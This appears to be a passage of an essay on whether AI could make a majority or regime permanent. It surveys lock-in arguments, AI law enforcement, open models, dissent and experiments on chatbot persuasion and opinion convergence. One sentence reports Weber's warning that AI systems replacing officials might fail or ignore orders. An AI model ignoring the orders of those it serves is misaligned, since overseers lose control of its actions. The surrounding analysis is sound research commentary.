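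MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant. But the ghosts would know nothing about the present, and whoever briefed them could influence their answer. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests briefing many copies differently and comparing their answers.

A parliament with a large enough majority could take the four steps, just as a dictator could. MacAskill thinks a single country could take them within its own borders without dominating the world. The result would last indefinitely if that country later became dominant or could keep its share of global power.

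MacAskill gives several reasons to expect leaders to try to entrench themselves. Rulers have often done so before. AI that speeds up its own development could put one country far ahead of the rest. The resulting upheaval would also give that country's leaders a respectable reason to build surveillance, such as stopping people from making bioweapons. Leaders who expected to live for centuries would have more to gain from staying in power.

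They could achieve permanence in stages. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its position for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanence depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which would take over 10,000 years, and the chance keeps shrinking towards zero after that. If the risk instead halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of survival never falls below about 81%. So a regime has to become safer with every stage, and MacAskill gives reasons to expect this but does not measure it.

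MacAskill argues that such a dictatorship might not watch its citizens at all. Most future beings will probably be AI systems, whose makers will be able to choose their preferences. With enough technology, parents could probably choose their children's preferences too. A ruler certain that nobody would ever rebel would not need surveillance. Critics of assistants also fear a population that does not want change, but in MacAskill's scenario somebody chooses the population's values before it exists.

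The claim depends heavily on "for certain". Making AI police reliably loyal is an unsolved problem, and the claim extends that problem to the whole population. It also doesn't cover people who are already alive, whom the ruler would still have to watch.

An ordinary majority could use the same technology. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and suggests moral progress may work the same way. If American parents had been able to fix their children's moral views in 1996, the majority against same-sex marriage might have lasted as long as parents kept doing so, without anyone breaking up a meeting or rigging an election.

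### Perfect enforcement by an elected majority

In another version of the fear, an elected majority passes ordinary laws, and AI systems catch nearly everyone who breaks them. This requires no future beings and no plan to hold on to power. People can still speak freely and vote the government out, as long as the majority keeps control of the AI systems, which is far from certain.

*AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (Penney and Schneier, 2023) describes how AI systems might enforce the law by sending people "microdirectives", legal instructions for each person's exact situation, such as how fast to drive to work or what they may say online. If someone ignored an instruction, the system would detect it, and prosecutors could use this as evidence. Copyright law already has a simple version, in which bots scan the internet for infringing material and send hundreds of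 millions of takedown notices. Penney and Schneier worry mainly that such law would be too vast and opaque for anyone to challenge in court, and that personal warnings from the authorities would have a strong chilling effect. They would confine microdirectives to areas such as routine administration, where basic freedoms are not at stake.

Even a clear and fair enforcement system could stop the law from changing. Custers (2023) argues in *The right to break the law* that disobedience helps legal systems adapt. People who break a rule that treats them unfairly can force it onto the political agenda. Some of them end up in court, where judges can reinterpret the rule or occasionally strike it down. Because the police cannot pursue every offence, they neglect rules that no longer seem important. For example, many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s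 and later repealed them.

AI threatens all of this by removing the shortage of enforcers. Custers notes that police often switch off their licence-plate readers because they cannot follow up all the matches. A system that could follow up every match by itself would have no such limit. Technology can also make an offence impossible, as speed bumps do with speeding and as drone software does by blocking flights near airports. This approach, which lawyers call technoregulation, leaves no offence to argue about and often no obvious person to sue.

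Custers compares lawbreaking to genetic mutation. Most mutations are useless or harmful, but a species without variation cannot adapt when its surroundings change. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because mutations happen by chance, while lawmakers can introduce variation on purpose by running a trial in one city, granting an exemption or copying another country. Tax rates often change without anyone having to evade tax first. The argument is strongest for laws that ban a practice outright, because then nobody in the country can lawfully find out what the practice is like.

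Cannabis and same-sex relations are the standard examples. In the essay discussed earlier, Marlinspike argued that perfect policing would have prevented the legalisation of both. More fundamentally, he argued that people can only want things they know about, and that experience changes what they want in a way that discussion does not. Schneier (2018) argues in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* that somebody first had to try cannabis in private and find that it did little harm. Users then formed a counterculture, and only after that did a political movement appear. Constant surveillance would have stopped the process at the first step, when it involved too few people to attract sympathy. Schneier admits that the real story is more complicated.

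The argument shows that some lawbreaking has helped to improve the law, but not that lawbreaking is good on balance. One reader of Schneier's *The Value of Breaking the Law* (2013), which recommended Marlinspike's essay, asked whether the Nazis or the Soviet Communists would have come to power without breaking laws. A state that could catch every offender might have stopped them too.

### Whether strict enforcement gets bad laws repealed

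Brian, another reader in the same discussion, thought Marlinspike had it backwards. Brian wrote that speed limits in much of the United States are absurdly low and survive because most people ignore them and get away with it. If every offence led to a ticket, drivers would demand better limits. On this view, lax enforcement protects bad laws because the people who would otherwise campaign against them already enjoy most of the benefits of repeal.

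The idea is much older than AI. In his inaugural address of March 1869, reprinted by Salem Press, President Ulysses S. Grant promised to execute every law, including those he disapproved of, and said the most effective way he knew to get bad laws repealed was "their stringent execution". Even the blasphemy laws Custers discusses fit this account fairly well, since people felt little urgency to repeal them once they had stopped hurting anyone.

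The reply works best when enforcing a law would punish a large part of the electorate. Custers reports 7.8 million traffic offences in 2020 in the Netherlands, a country of about 17 million people. An elected government that punished every act of speeding there would soon face complaints from voters. If a ban covers something that only 3% of people want to do, strict enforcement makes those people angrier, but they can win a vote only with help from people the ban does not affect. Such people often become sympathetic after seeing the practice or meeting someone who engages in it, and strict enforcement makes both less likely. So the pressure that Grant counted on is weakest for small minorities, who have the most to fear from a permanent majority.

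Even where many voters suffer, they may blame the enforcement rather than the law. Iowa's Senate voted in 2018 to ban traffic cameras, and some supporters of the ban argued that drivers should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with an offence. They wanted looser enforcement but did not try to change the speed limits. This supports Marlinspike's argument, since it suggests that voters may refuse to live under perfect enforcement. But a government could also relieve the pressure by exempting the people who matter to it. Another of Schneier's readers predicted that a society with perfect enforcement would either change its laws or write privileges for certain people into them.

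Racial segregation in the American South is a harder case for both sides. A reader, Mike B, wrote that the Jim Crow laws were very well enforced and that few Black people dared to break them until the civil rights movement did so in large numbers. If he is right, decades of strict enforcement did not lead to repeal, contrary to what Grant would have expected. Many of the people who suffered most could not vote. Yet the laws did eventually fall, so strict enforcement did not make them permanent either.

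Mike B overstates how rarely people resisted. In 1892 Homer Plessy deliberately broke Louisiana's law on segregated trains to bring a test case, the kind of challenge that Custers wants to protect. Breaking a law gives judges a chance to change it, but they may uphold it instead, as the Supreme Court did in Plessy's case. Its ruling gave segregation legal backing for more than half a century.

Mike B concluded that no unsustainable legal regime lasts long, because enforcement costs money and the money runs out. Cheap AI enforcement would weaken that protection. Whether a system punishes offences or prevents them also matters. The civil rights movement gained support partly because the public saw police arresting peaceful protesters. A system that punished every offender would produce more such scenes. A system that prevented offences, by locking a door before a protester reached it or cancelling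 their ticket on the way, would give the public much less to see.

Custers proposes letting the people who apply the law decide whether to enforce it, with a human involved in each decision and officers free to overlook an offence if they explain why. The proposal does not include a right to break the law, which would make rules pointless. Human discretion would slow an automated system down and preserve some room for experiment, but it would do least for people whose views officers do not share or actively dislike. Sheriffs in the segregated South, for example, had plenty of discretion and seldom used it to help protesters.

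## The view that fears of permanence are overstated

Optimists can concede that AI harms dissent, because their case requires only one lasting weakness in a majority's hold on power or opinion, such as a rival assistant, a protest nobody foresaw or a ruler's mistake. Most of their arguments concern either assistants or enforcement systems, and an argument against one fear often doesn't address the other.

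### Switching assistants or running an open model

Users who dislike an assistant's lean can tell it to argue the other side, switch to a competitor or run an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model. The developer cannot then change how someone else's copy answers.

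The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that democracy needs this kind of choice. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told the VivaTech conference that every model has a bias, as every newspaper does, and that people will get most of their information through assistants. He said democracy is in "big trouble" without a variety of assistants that share an open base model, so his optimism depends on that variety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is more confident in *The Future is for Everyone*, though his company has its own assistant to promote. He calls a balance of power the foundation of safety and expects people to gain more influence over the future as everyone gets stronger tools.

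Open models are now close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. These figures exclude any stronger models that companies have not released.

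Much older and smaller models can write the case for an unpopular view, so a delay of a few months hardly matters to someone who wants to read it. The largest open models are too big for a home computer, but Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

Habit is a bigger obstacle. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that 86% of American chatbot-app users regularly used only one such app (opening it at least five times in a month) in the second quarter of 2026. Most groups of users who downloaded a rival app then increased their time in their old one. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, but they cut their time in ChatGPT by only 13.5%.

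Many people also use whatever comes with their device. Among users of AI platforms, 73% of those with Android phones used Google's Gemini, compared with 49% of those with iPhones. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* attributes this gap mostly to default placement. In a survey of 2,002 British adults, *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that about three-quarters of weekly users do not adjust their chatbot's tone settings. This finding is about tone rather than politics, and users can ask for an opposing argument without changing any setting, but it suggests that most people accept what they get.

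People switch AI assistants over time. EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* reports that the share of recent American users who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 percentage points between February and July 2026, while Gemini's share rose by 6.8. *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future* examined app-store data for seven assistants up to December 2025 and found no sign that one would take the whole market. But moving from ChatGPT to Gemini does little to help a minority view if both lean the same way, and the comparison of 21 models by Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggests they might.

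Open models may have biases of their own. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that firms in authoritarian countries develop many of the widely available ones, and that outsiders cannot easily check them for hidden constraints. Governments could also restrict open models. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 the US government debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

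A choice of models therefore works well against majority-leaning assistants for people who already suspect that they are missing an argument, and less well for everyone else. It does almost nothing against enforcement systems. Someone who drafts a leaflet with an open model on a laptop leaves no record on a company's server, but once they hand it out in the street, the police can identify them as easily as if they had written it by hand.

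### Dominant broadcasters and churches

Earlier societies also took their opinions from a few sources. From the 1950s to the 1990s, three networks dominated American television news. Matthews's *Pro-social media* describes television news in that period as perhaps the best example of a technology that makes people's views converge. The networks wanted the largest audience and relied on official sources, so they seldom gave airtime to unusual opinions. Yet during those decades most Americans turned against the Vietnam War and came to accept marriage between Black and white people. In Ireland, the Catholic Church ran most of the schools, but voters still legalised divorce in 1995 and same-sex marriage in 2015. Majorities are also coalitions that shift from issue to issue, so a default that favours the majority on every question would not keep the same people on the winning side.

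Critics of assistants reply that an assistant, unlike a newsreader, can answer a person's objections. People also discuss personal matters with assistants. In Enock and Metgetts's survey, 31% of weekly users said they used chatbots for personal and emotional support, and a quarter had deep conversations with them at least occasionally, a category that included religion and morality. Respondents trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, though less than experts, online search, or friends and family on most topics. The sample came from an online panel in which 93% had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 survey by Ipsos for the BBC, so these figures probably overstate national trust in chatbots.

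The networks learned from their audience through ratings, but they could only change the programme for everyone at once. Television also showed viewers things they had not asked to see, whereas an assistant usually answers only the question a user thinks to ask. Americans who had no interest in civil rights, for example, saw police dogs attack marchers in Birmingham, Alabama, on the evening news.

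Answers tailored to each user could also preserve disagreement. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* notes that models tend to agree with their users, even on beliefs that a prompt only hints at. A socialist and a conservative who would have watched the same news bulletin in 1965 might now get different answers to the same question. If so, neither would be pulled towards the majority, though each would have less reason to take the other's arguments seriously.

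However, tailoring may matter less than daily use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some used a model that remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a survey, and others used one with no personal information. Several changes in how people interacted with the AI came mainly from repeated exposure, whether or not the model was personalised. A five-day experiment on advice is weak evidence about political opinion over decades.

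The precedent shows that people who share a few trusted sources can still change their minds, as long as they also learn from events and from one another. It is not reassuring about enforcement, because churches that could call on the state to suppress dissent were much harder to displace, as Mill's examples of Spain and Italy show.

### Dissenters who use AI

Another hope is that AI will help people whom governments want to silence. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* describes optimists who think chatbots could undermine dictatorships because chatbots are hard to censor, and mentions a *Wall Street Journal* editorial titled "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism". A chatbot can translate an appeal for foreign readers, explain a detainee's rights, help a small group plan a campaign and search hours of video for evidence of police violence.

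Dissenters have already used AI to speak when speaking in person was impossible or dangerous. In December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, played a speech in an AI copy of his voice at an online rally. Candidates his party backed won the most seats of any group in the February 2024 election, but rival parties formed the government. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, journalists used AI-generated newsreaders so that the authorities could not identify and arrest a human presenter. Nicolás Maduro still began another presidential term in January 2025.

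In both countries AI got a message out but could not make those in power act on it. AI legal help has the same limit. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified after he demonstrated alone in 2019. Glukhin won at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023. A chatbot could help many others draft such a complaint, but Russia stopped recognising the court in 2022.

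The state may also gain more from the same tools. *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (Weber, 2025) argues that cheap, capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek make repression cheaper too. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) gives the example of police using such models to search hundreds of thousands of surveillance cameras in real time for a person in a green hoodie. A human rights group could use similar software to find an officer who beat a protester, but the police own the cameras. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who are otherwise sceptical of AI-backed repression, agree that regimes currently have the advantage in capabilities, largely because they have more resources.

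Governments and dissenters differ in their powers as well as their resources. Dissenters mostly use AI to answer questions, and sometimes to watch, whereas a government can also use it to decide who may travel and to stop everyone else at the gate. The argument that dissenters can use AI too is therefore a partial answer to enforcement systems. It works best where courts, newspapers and elections still function, because better evidence or a better speech can change the outcome there.

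### False alarms and unpredictable people

Some sceptics doubt that even a powerful state can use AI to control its population. Weber takes this view in his essay on the surveillance state, though he does not play down China's technology. He reports that the country has 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens. Two cities have begun to use a Lenovo system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Weber still thinks that the Communist Party will remain vulnerable, because people are inventive and officials make mistakes.

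His best example is the 2024 craze for night rides in Henan province, when tens of thousands of students cycled 65 kilometres from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. The authorities watched the rides for weeks with cameras and drones, but the rides' popularity still surprised them. In early November, with bicycles clogging the highway, the authorities abruptly stopped the rides. The students carried national flags and were not protesting, but preventing large crowds is one of the party's main security aims.

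But it did break up the crowd. A government can be surprised often and still survive, as long as it reacts before the crowd becomes a rival power. Weber acknowledges that regimes that rely on digital repression last longer than those that do not. His stronger claim, which nobody has yet tested, is that no number of robots and cameras could contain the unrest if the party failed to deliver prosperity.

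Anastasopoulos and Lian offer a statistical argument. A system that predicts who is a threat needs a threshold for flagging people. A low threshold flags many innocent people, who may then turn against the regime, and a high one misses real threats. Because threats are rare, even an accurate system will mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a threat and the system correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of everyone else. Among a million people, it will flag 99 of the 100 threats and 9,999 harmless people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged is a threat.

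Their conclusion that better AI cannot remove this problem goes too far. If a second, independent check were also 99% accurate, it would leave about 98 threats and 100 harmless people on the list. A third would leave about 97 threats and one harmless person. The checks would have to make different mistakes, which is unlikely if they all use the same data. But AI agents that cheaply gathered new evidence on each suspect could largely meet this condition.

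The arithmetic also applies only to finding hidden opponents. People who speak at rallies or stand for office have already identified themselves, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects. An enforcement system could therefore stop a movement from growing without predicting who its hidden supporters are.

Human officials still do much of the work that AI cannot do. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that social control in China depends on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. Chinese police follow the maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders", according to Weber, and their robots may not arrest anyone. In Iran, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount, cameras that detected women without headscarves did not stop women from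 defying the dress code or millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The regime survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

These limits apply while enforcement systems depend on people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* shares the lock-in argument's premise that advanced AI could end this dependence. Weber thinks a ruler who replaced fallible officials with AI would face new dangers, since systems that nobody fully understands might fail or ignore orders.

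### Rulers who believe their own data

A regime can also lose control by misunderstanding its own country. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could weaken autocracies by feeding their ideology back to them. Suppose a government trains a model to predict unrest from the complaints that citizens file. The most frightened district files the fewest complaints, so the model rates it as the most contented. The leaders then do nothing about its grievances, and because nobody dares to correct them, they train the next model on the same misleading data.

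Anastasopoulos and Lian note that local officials may further distort information about unrest, hiding it when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance. Officials may also use a system for their own ends. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly switched bank customers' Covid health codes to red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

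One reply is that, as Weber reports, China's leaders want direct feeds from cameras and sensors so that they no longer depend on what local officials tell them. Another comes from Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, who, according to the Journal of Democracy's *AI's Democracy Dilemma*, think autocracies have the advantage because they can collect valuable data from democracies. Direct feeds and foreign data would both improve a regime's technology more than its understanding of its people. Cameras can be used to count a crowd, but neither they nor foreign data can show how many people who stayed at home agree with it.

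A misled government can still survive, however. Farrell and colleagues warn in their subtitle that AI makes dictators more dangerous, and a deluded ruler with a loyal army can last a long time. Their argument also applies less to an elected majority, at least at first. While critics can publish and opponents can win elections, the government has other ways to discover its mistakes. If it uses an enforcement system to silence critics and opponents, it loses those sources and may no longer know whether it still represents a majority.

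### Slow adoption and resistant institutions

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, makes the best-known case against sudden change. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society only as fast as people and organisations could adapt. On this view, even if a model could run a police force, budgets, regulations, incompatible databases and officers who do not trust it would slow its adoption.

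China's experience fits this view well. Weber writes that the country began digitising its ministries 25 years ago and has spent the past 15 trying to join up its data. Cities and provinces bought equipment from different firms, and even within a city the police often use software that does not work with other services. The first two regions to share data across provincial borders cover about a fifth of the population.

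Chat assistants have spread much faster. Enock and Margetts cite surveys in which the share of the British public that had used a language model rose from 40% in 2025 to 58% in 2026. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to doubt fears about enforcement systems than fears about assistants, which millions of people can use without any new police procedure.

Narayanan and Kapoor have defended the thesis through 2026, but with a condition. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They also see a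 growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and messier, open-ended work. That gap is less reassuring about policing, because matching a face to a photograph has an easily checked answer.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes several of the original essay's claims, including its predictions that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if the prediction about persuasion is right, it does not rule out the fear that assistants could make a majority permanent, because agreeing with the majority is seldom against a person's interests.

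Delay also matters less for a permanent majority than for jobs or economic growth, because a system that takes 40 years to build could still keep a party in power for the next 200. Kapoor and colleagues say institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. A ruling majority may carry out that reform itself, and it could use it to remove the courts and procedures that had slowed its police.

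## Do majority-leaning answers reduce disagreement among people?

Researchers can test whether majority-leaning answers lead people who use assistants to disagree less. "Less dissent" could mean four things: individuals may change their minds, opinions across a population may become more similar, people who still disagree may stop saying so, or dissenters may become too few or too scattered to organise. Researchers have measured the first many times, the second in only a few studies, and the third hardly at all with chatbots. None of the experiments below measured the fourth.

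The first two are easy to confuse. Suppose five people rate their support for a policy at 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 out of 100. If an assistant raises each rating by 10 points, the average rises from 50 to 60, but the five people disagree as much as before. If it instead moves each rating a fifth of the way towards 100, the ratings become 36, 52, 60, 68 and 84. The average is again 60, but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrinks from 60 points to 48. Most experiments report only the average, so readers cannot tell which of these happened.

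### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggested text from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. In a survey a few minutes later, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The effect on writing was about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people normally differ), and the effect on attitudes was about a fifth.

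Laziness does not fully explain this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Most also did not notice the slant. When the suggestions supported their opinion, 10% thought the suggestions were unbalanced, and when the suggestions opposed it, 30% did.

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments, with 2,582 participants, on topics where opinions are more entrenched, such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (March 2026), participants who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. This included people who accepted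 none of the suggestions. About three-quarters thought the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did little to prevent the shift.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for why the suggestions affected even people who rejected all of them. Writers who see text appear at the cursor stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging the ideas on the screen. For example, a writer who rejects a suggested argument about the Eighth Amendment has still spent that time thinking about the amendment.

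These assistants leaned much more strongly than a majority-leaning default usually would. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported the side the researchers had chosen. The experiments therefore show what a determined company or government could do with a writing tool, and they probably overstate the effect of an ordinary tool whose lean is unintended.

AI can also change what people write without changing what they think. In a small study, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on a question that invited them to take a side. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among those who wrote without one. The writers may have kept their opinions, but readers would have seen fewer people defend one, so a view could come to look rare even before it lost any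 supporters.

### Conversations designed to persuade

The largest experiments test chatbots that try to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking for about nine minutes with a model told to argue for it. Averaged across versions of the experiment, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed.

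The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and evidence, although the most persuasive versions also got more of their facts wrong. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. This partly supports the fear about assistants, since it suggests that a default answer given to everyone is almost as persuasive as one tailored to each person.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested in four experiments whether talking with an AI could change people's preferences in the United States and Polish presidential elections, the Canadian federal election and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. After three to five rounds of conversation, preferences had shifted more than researchers usually find with political advertising. But the participants knew that the AI would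 try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real political settings.

Chatbots are now also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, including four world champions. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. When the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached.

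Most of this shift fades, which makes its size less alarming. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after slightly longer. A single conversation therefore has some lasting effect, and because an assistant is available every day, it could keep renewing that effect.

To estimate roughly what repeated conversations might do, suppose that each one moves a person by 9.4 points and that 40% of the accumulated shift survives each month. With one conversation a month, the shift would level off at about 15.7 points, where the monthly loss equals the gain from the next conversation. If the conversations ended, about one point would remain three months later. Both assumptions may be wrong. Whatever survives the first month may last, and the tenth conversation about immigration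 probably persuades less than the first. But if the calculation is roughly right, this kind of influence disappears unless the conversations continue.

Persuasion can also work against the majority. The models argued for whichever position the researchers assigned, and a chatbot that converts half of its opponents would be even more useful to a movement with 20% support than to one with 80%. The movement wouldn't need an expensive system, either. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open model small enough to run on a laptop and used a second model to select the most persuasive of its possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o. These experiments are evidence for a permanent majority only if one side's assistant reaches far more people than the other's.

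### What happens to the spread of opinion

People who ask an assistant about tax policy seldom ask it to persuade them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) came closer to ordinary use by not telling the models to persuade, and they also measured the spread of opinion directly. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading models. Three quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals on topics such as taxes, voting and energy, while a control group talked about travel. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of those who discussed policy said that their views had changed.

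The six models affected people in very similar ways, as one would expect if models share a default. The standard deviation of people's ratings rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas it should have fallen if this default drew people together. The increase was not clearly different from the change in the control group, so the conversations probably neither narrowed nor widened disagreement by much. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also hardly changed.

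Earlier groups of Americans had discussed the same proposals with one another, after reading balanced briefings and questioning experts. Their standard deviation fell by 0.13, and the gap between the parties shrank by 0.31 points. So people converged more after talking to other people than after talking to chatbots. Less disagreement is not always a loss, since few critics of AI would object to citizens agreeing more after listening to one another.

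Assistants may fail to narrow opinion partly because they move toward the user's view. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated issues with a chatbot that started from a different position. The chatbot moved 1.2 points on the study's rating scale. The people moved only 0.12 points more than a control group that read fixed statements, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 1,000 people talked to assistants with different opinions. They preferred the assistants that agreed with them and found them more trustworthy. A company that wanted to please its customers would therefore have a reason to let its assistant agree with dissenters too.

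The effect may differ for groups that already agree among themselves. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated discussions in which like-minded members reinforced one another's opinions and a neutral language model pulled those opinions back towards the middle. Mill thought that unpopular views survive in small circles, and an assistant that made opinions in every such circle more moderate could weaken those views without favouring the majority. But these discussions were simulated, and members of a real circle can stop consulting the assistant.

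Other researchers test whether chatbots can make political opponents dislike each other less. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used chatbots that disagreed with their supposed party's line and reported that this helped. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), arguing with an AI partner did not reduce hostility overall compared with a similar task without AI, although it looked more promising when people defended their own side. We can't infer much about dissent from either result, because a country's politics can become friendlier while unpopular opinions remain just as common. Dissenters may also find it easier to recruit people who do not hate them.

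### Evidence from longer use

A ten-minute conversation cannot show what years of use would do. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how chatbots affect people over time. The controlled trials it describes lasted three to twelve weeks and tracked outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and emotional dependence. None tested whether users' political opinions converge. Mitchell and colleagues also note that persuasion research has concentrated on single sessions, although influence that builds up over many sessions is harder to detect.

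The best-known attempt to find convergence in everyday use is by Qiu and colleagues, whose mathematical model of the feedback loop was described earlier. They analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, held over 12 months on a website other than ChatGPT's own. They used a language model to pick out the concepts in users' messages and arranged these in a tree that branches from broad subjects into specific ones. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is higher the farther apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree.

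If the loop were working, diversity should fall over time. It fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues then used a method called a regression kink design to examine three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences, such as a changing mix of users, act gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch suggests that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three dates.

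The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users to check whether the change was just due to new users arriving. All six versions of this test pointed towards lower diversity after an update, but only two were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

This is weak evidence for the loop. Qiu and colleagues call it early-stage and say they are not certain why diversity dropped. Even if the updates caused the drop, the newer training data may not be the reason. A new version also has different abilities and a different style, and people may have found it useful for a narrower range of tasks. The measure also captures what people write about rather than what they believe. A thousand messages about abortion would look very uniform even if half the writers wanted to ban it and half wanted to legalise it.

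Laboratory evidence for a loop is stronger, but it is about simpler judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw the answer of a biased AI system. They changed about a third of their answers when the AI disagreed and almost none when it agreed, and they became more biased themselves. But they had no stake in the question, and people would presumably be more stubborn about religion.

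### The spiral of silence

An opinion can disappear from public life even if everyone who holds it still believes it. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this the spiral of silence. *Beyond Trolling* (2020) summarises the theory as saying that people use the media to judge which opinions are prevailing, and those who believe they are outnumbered keep quiet because they fear isolation. Their silence makes their opinion look even rarer, so more of its supporters fall silent.

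An assistant cannot shun anyone, but it could still set off the spiral by giving people a false idea of what others think. If a user asks about a policy that 40% of the country supports and the assistant treats it as eccentric, the user may decide not to mention it at work. The neutral essays described above could have the same effect on their readers.

This is hard to measure. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) points out that posts collected from an online community will miss the opinions that members hold back. The study instead used a language model to suggest topics that might be awkward in a particular Reddit community, then surveyed the members about them.

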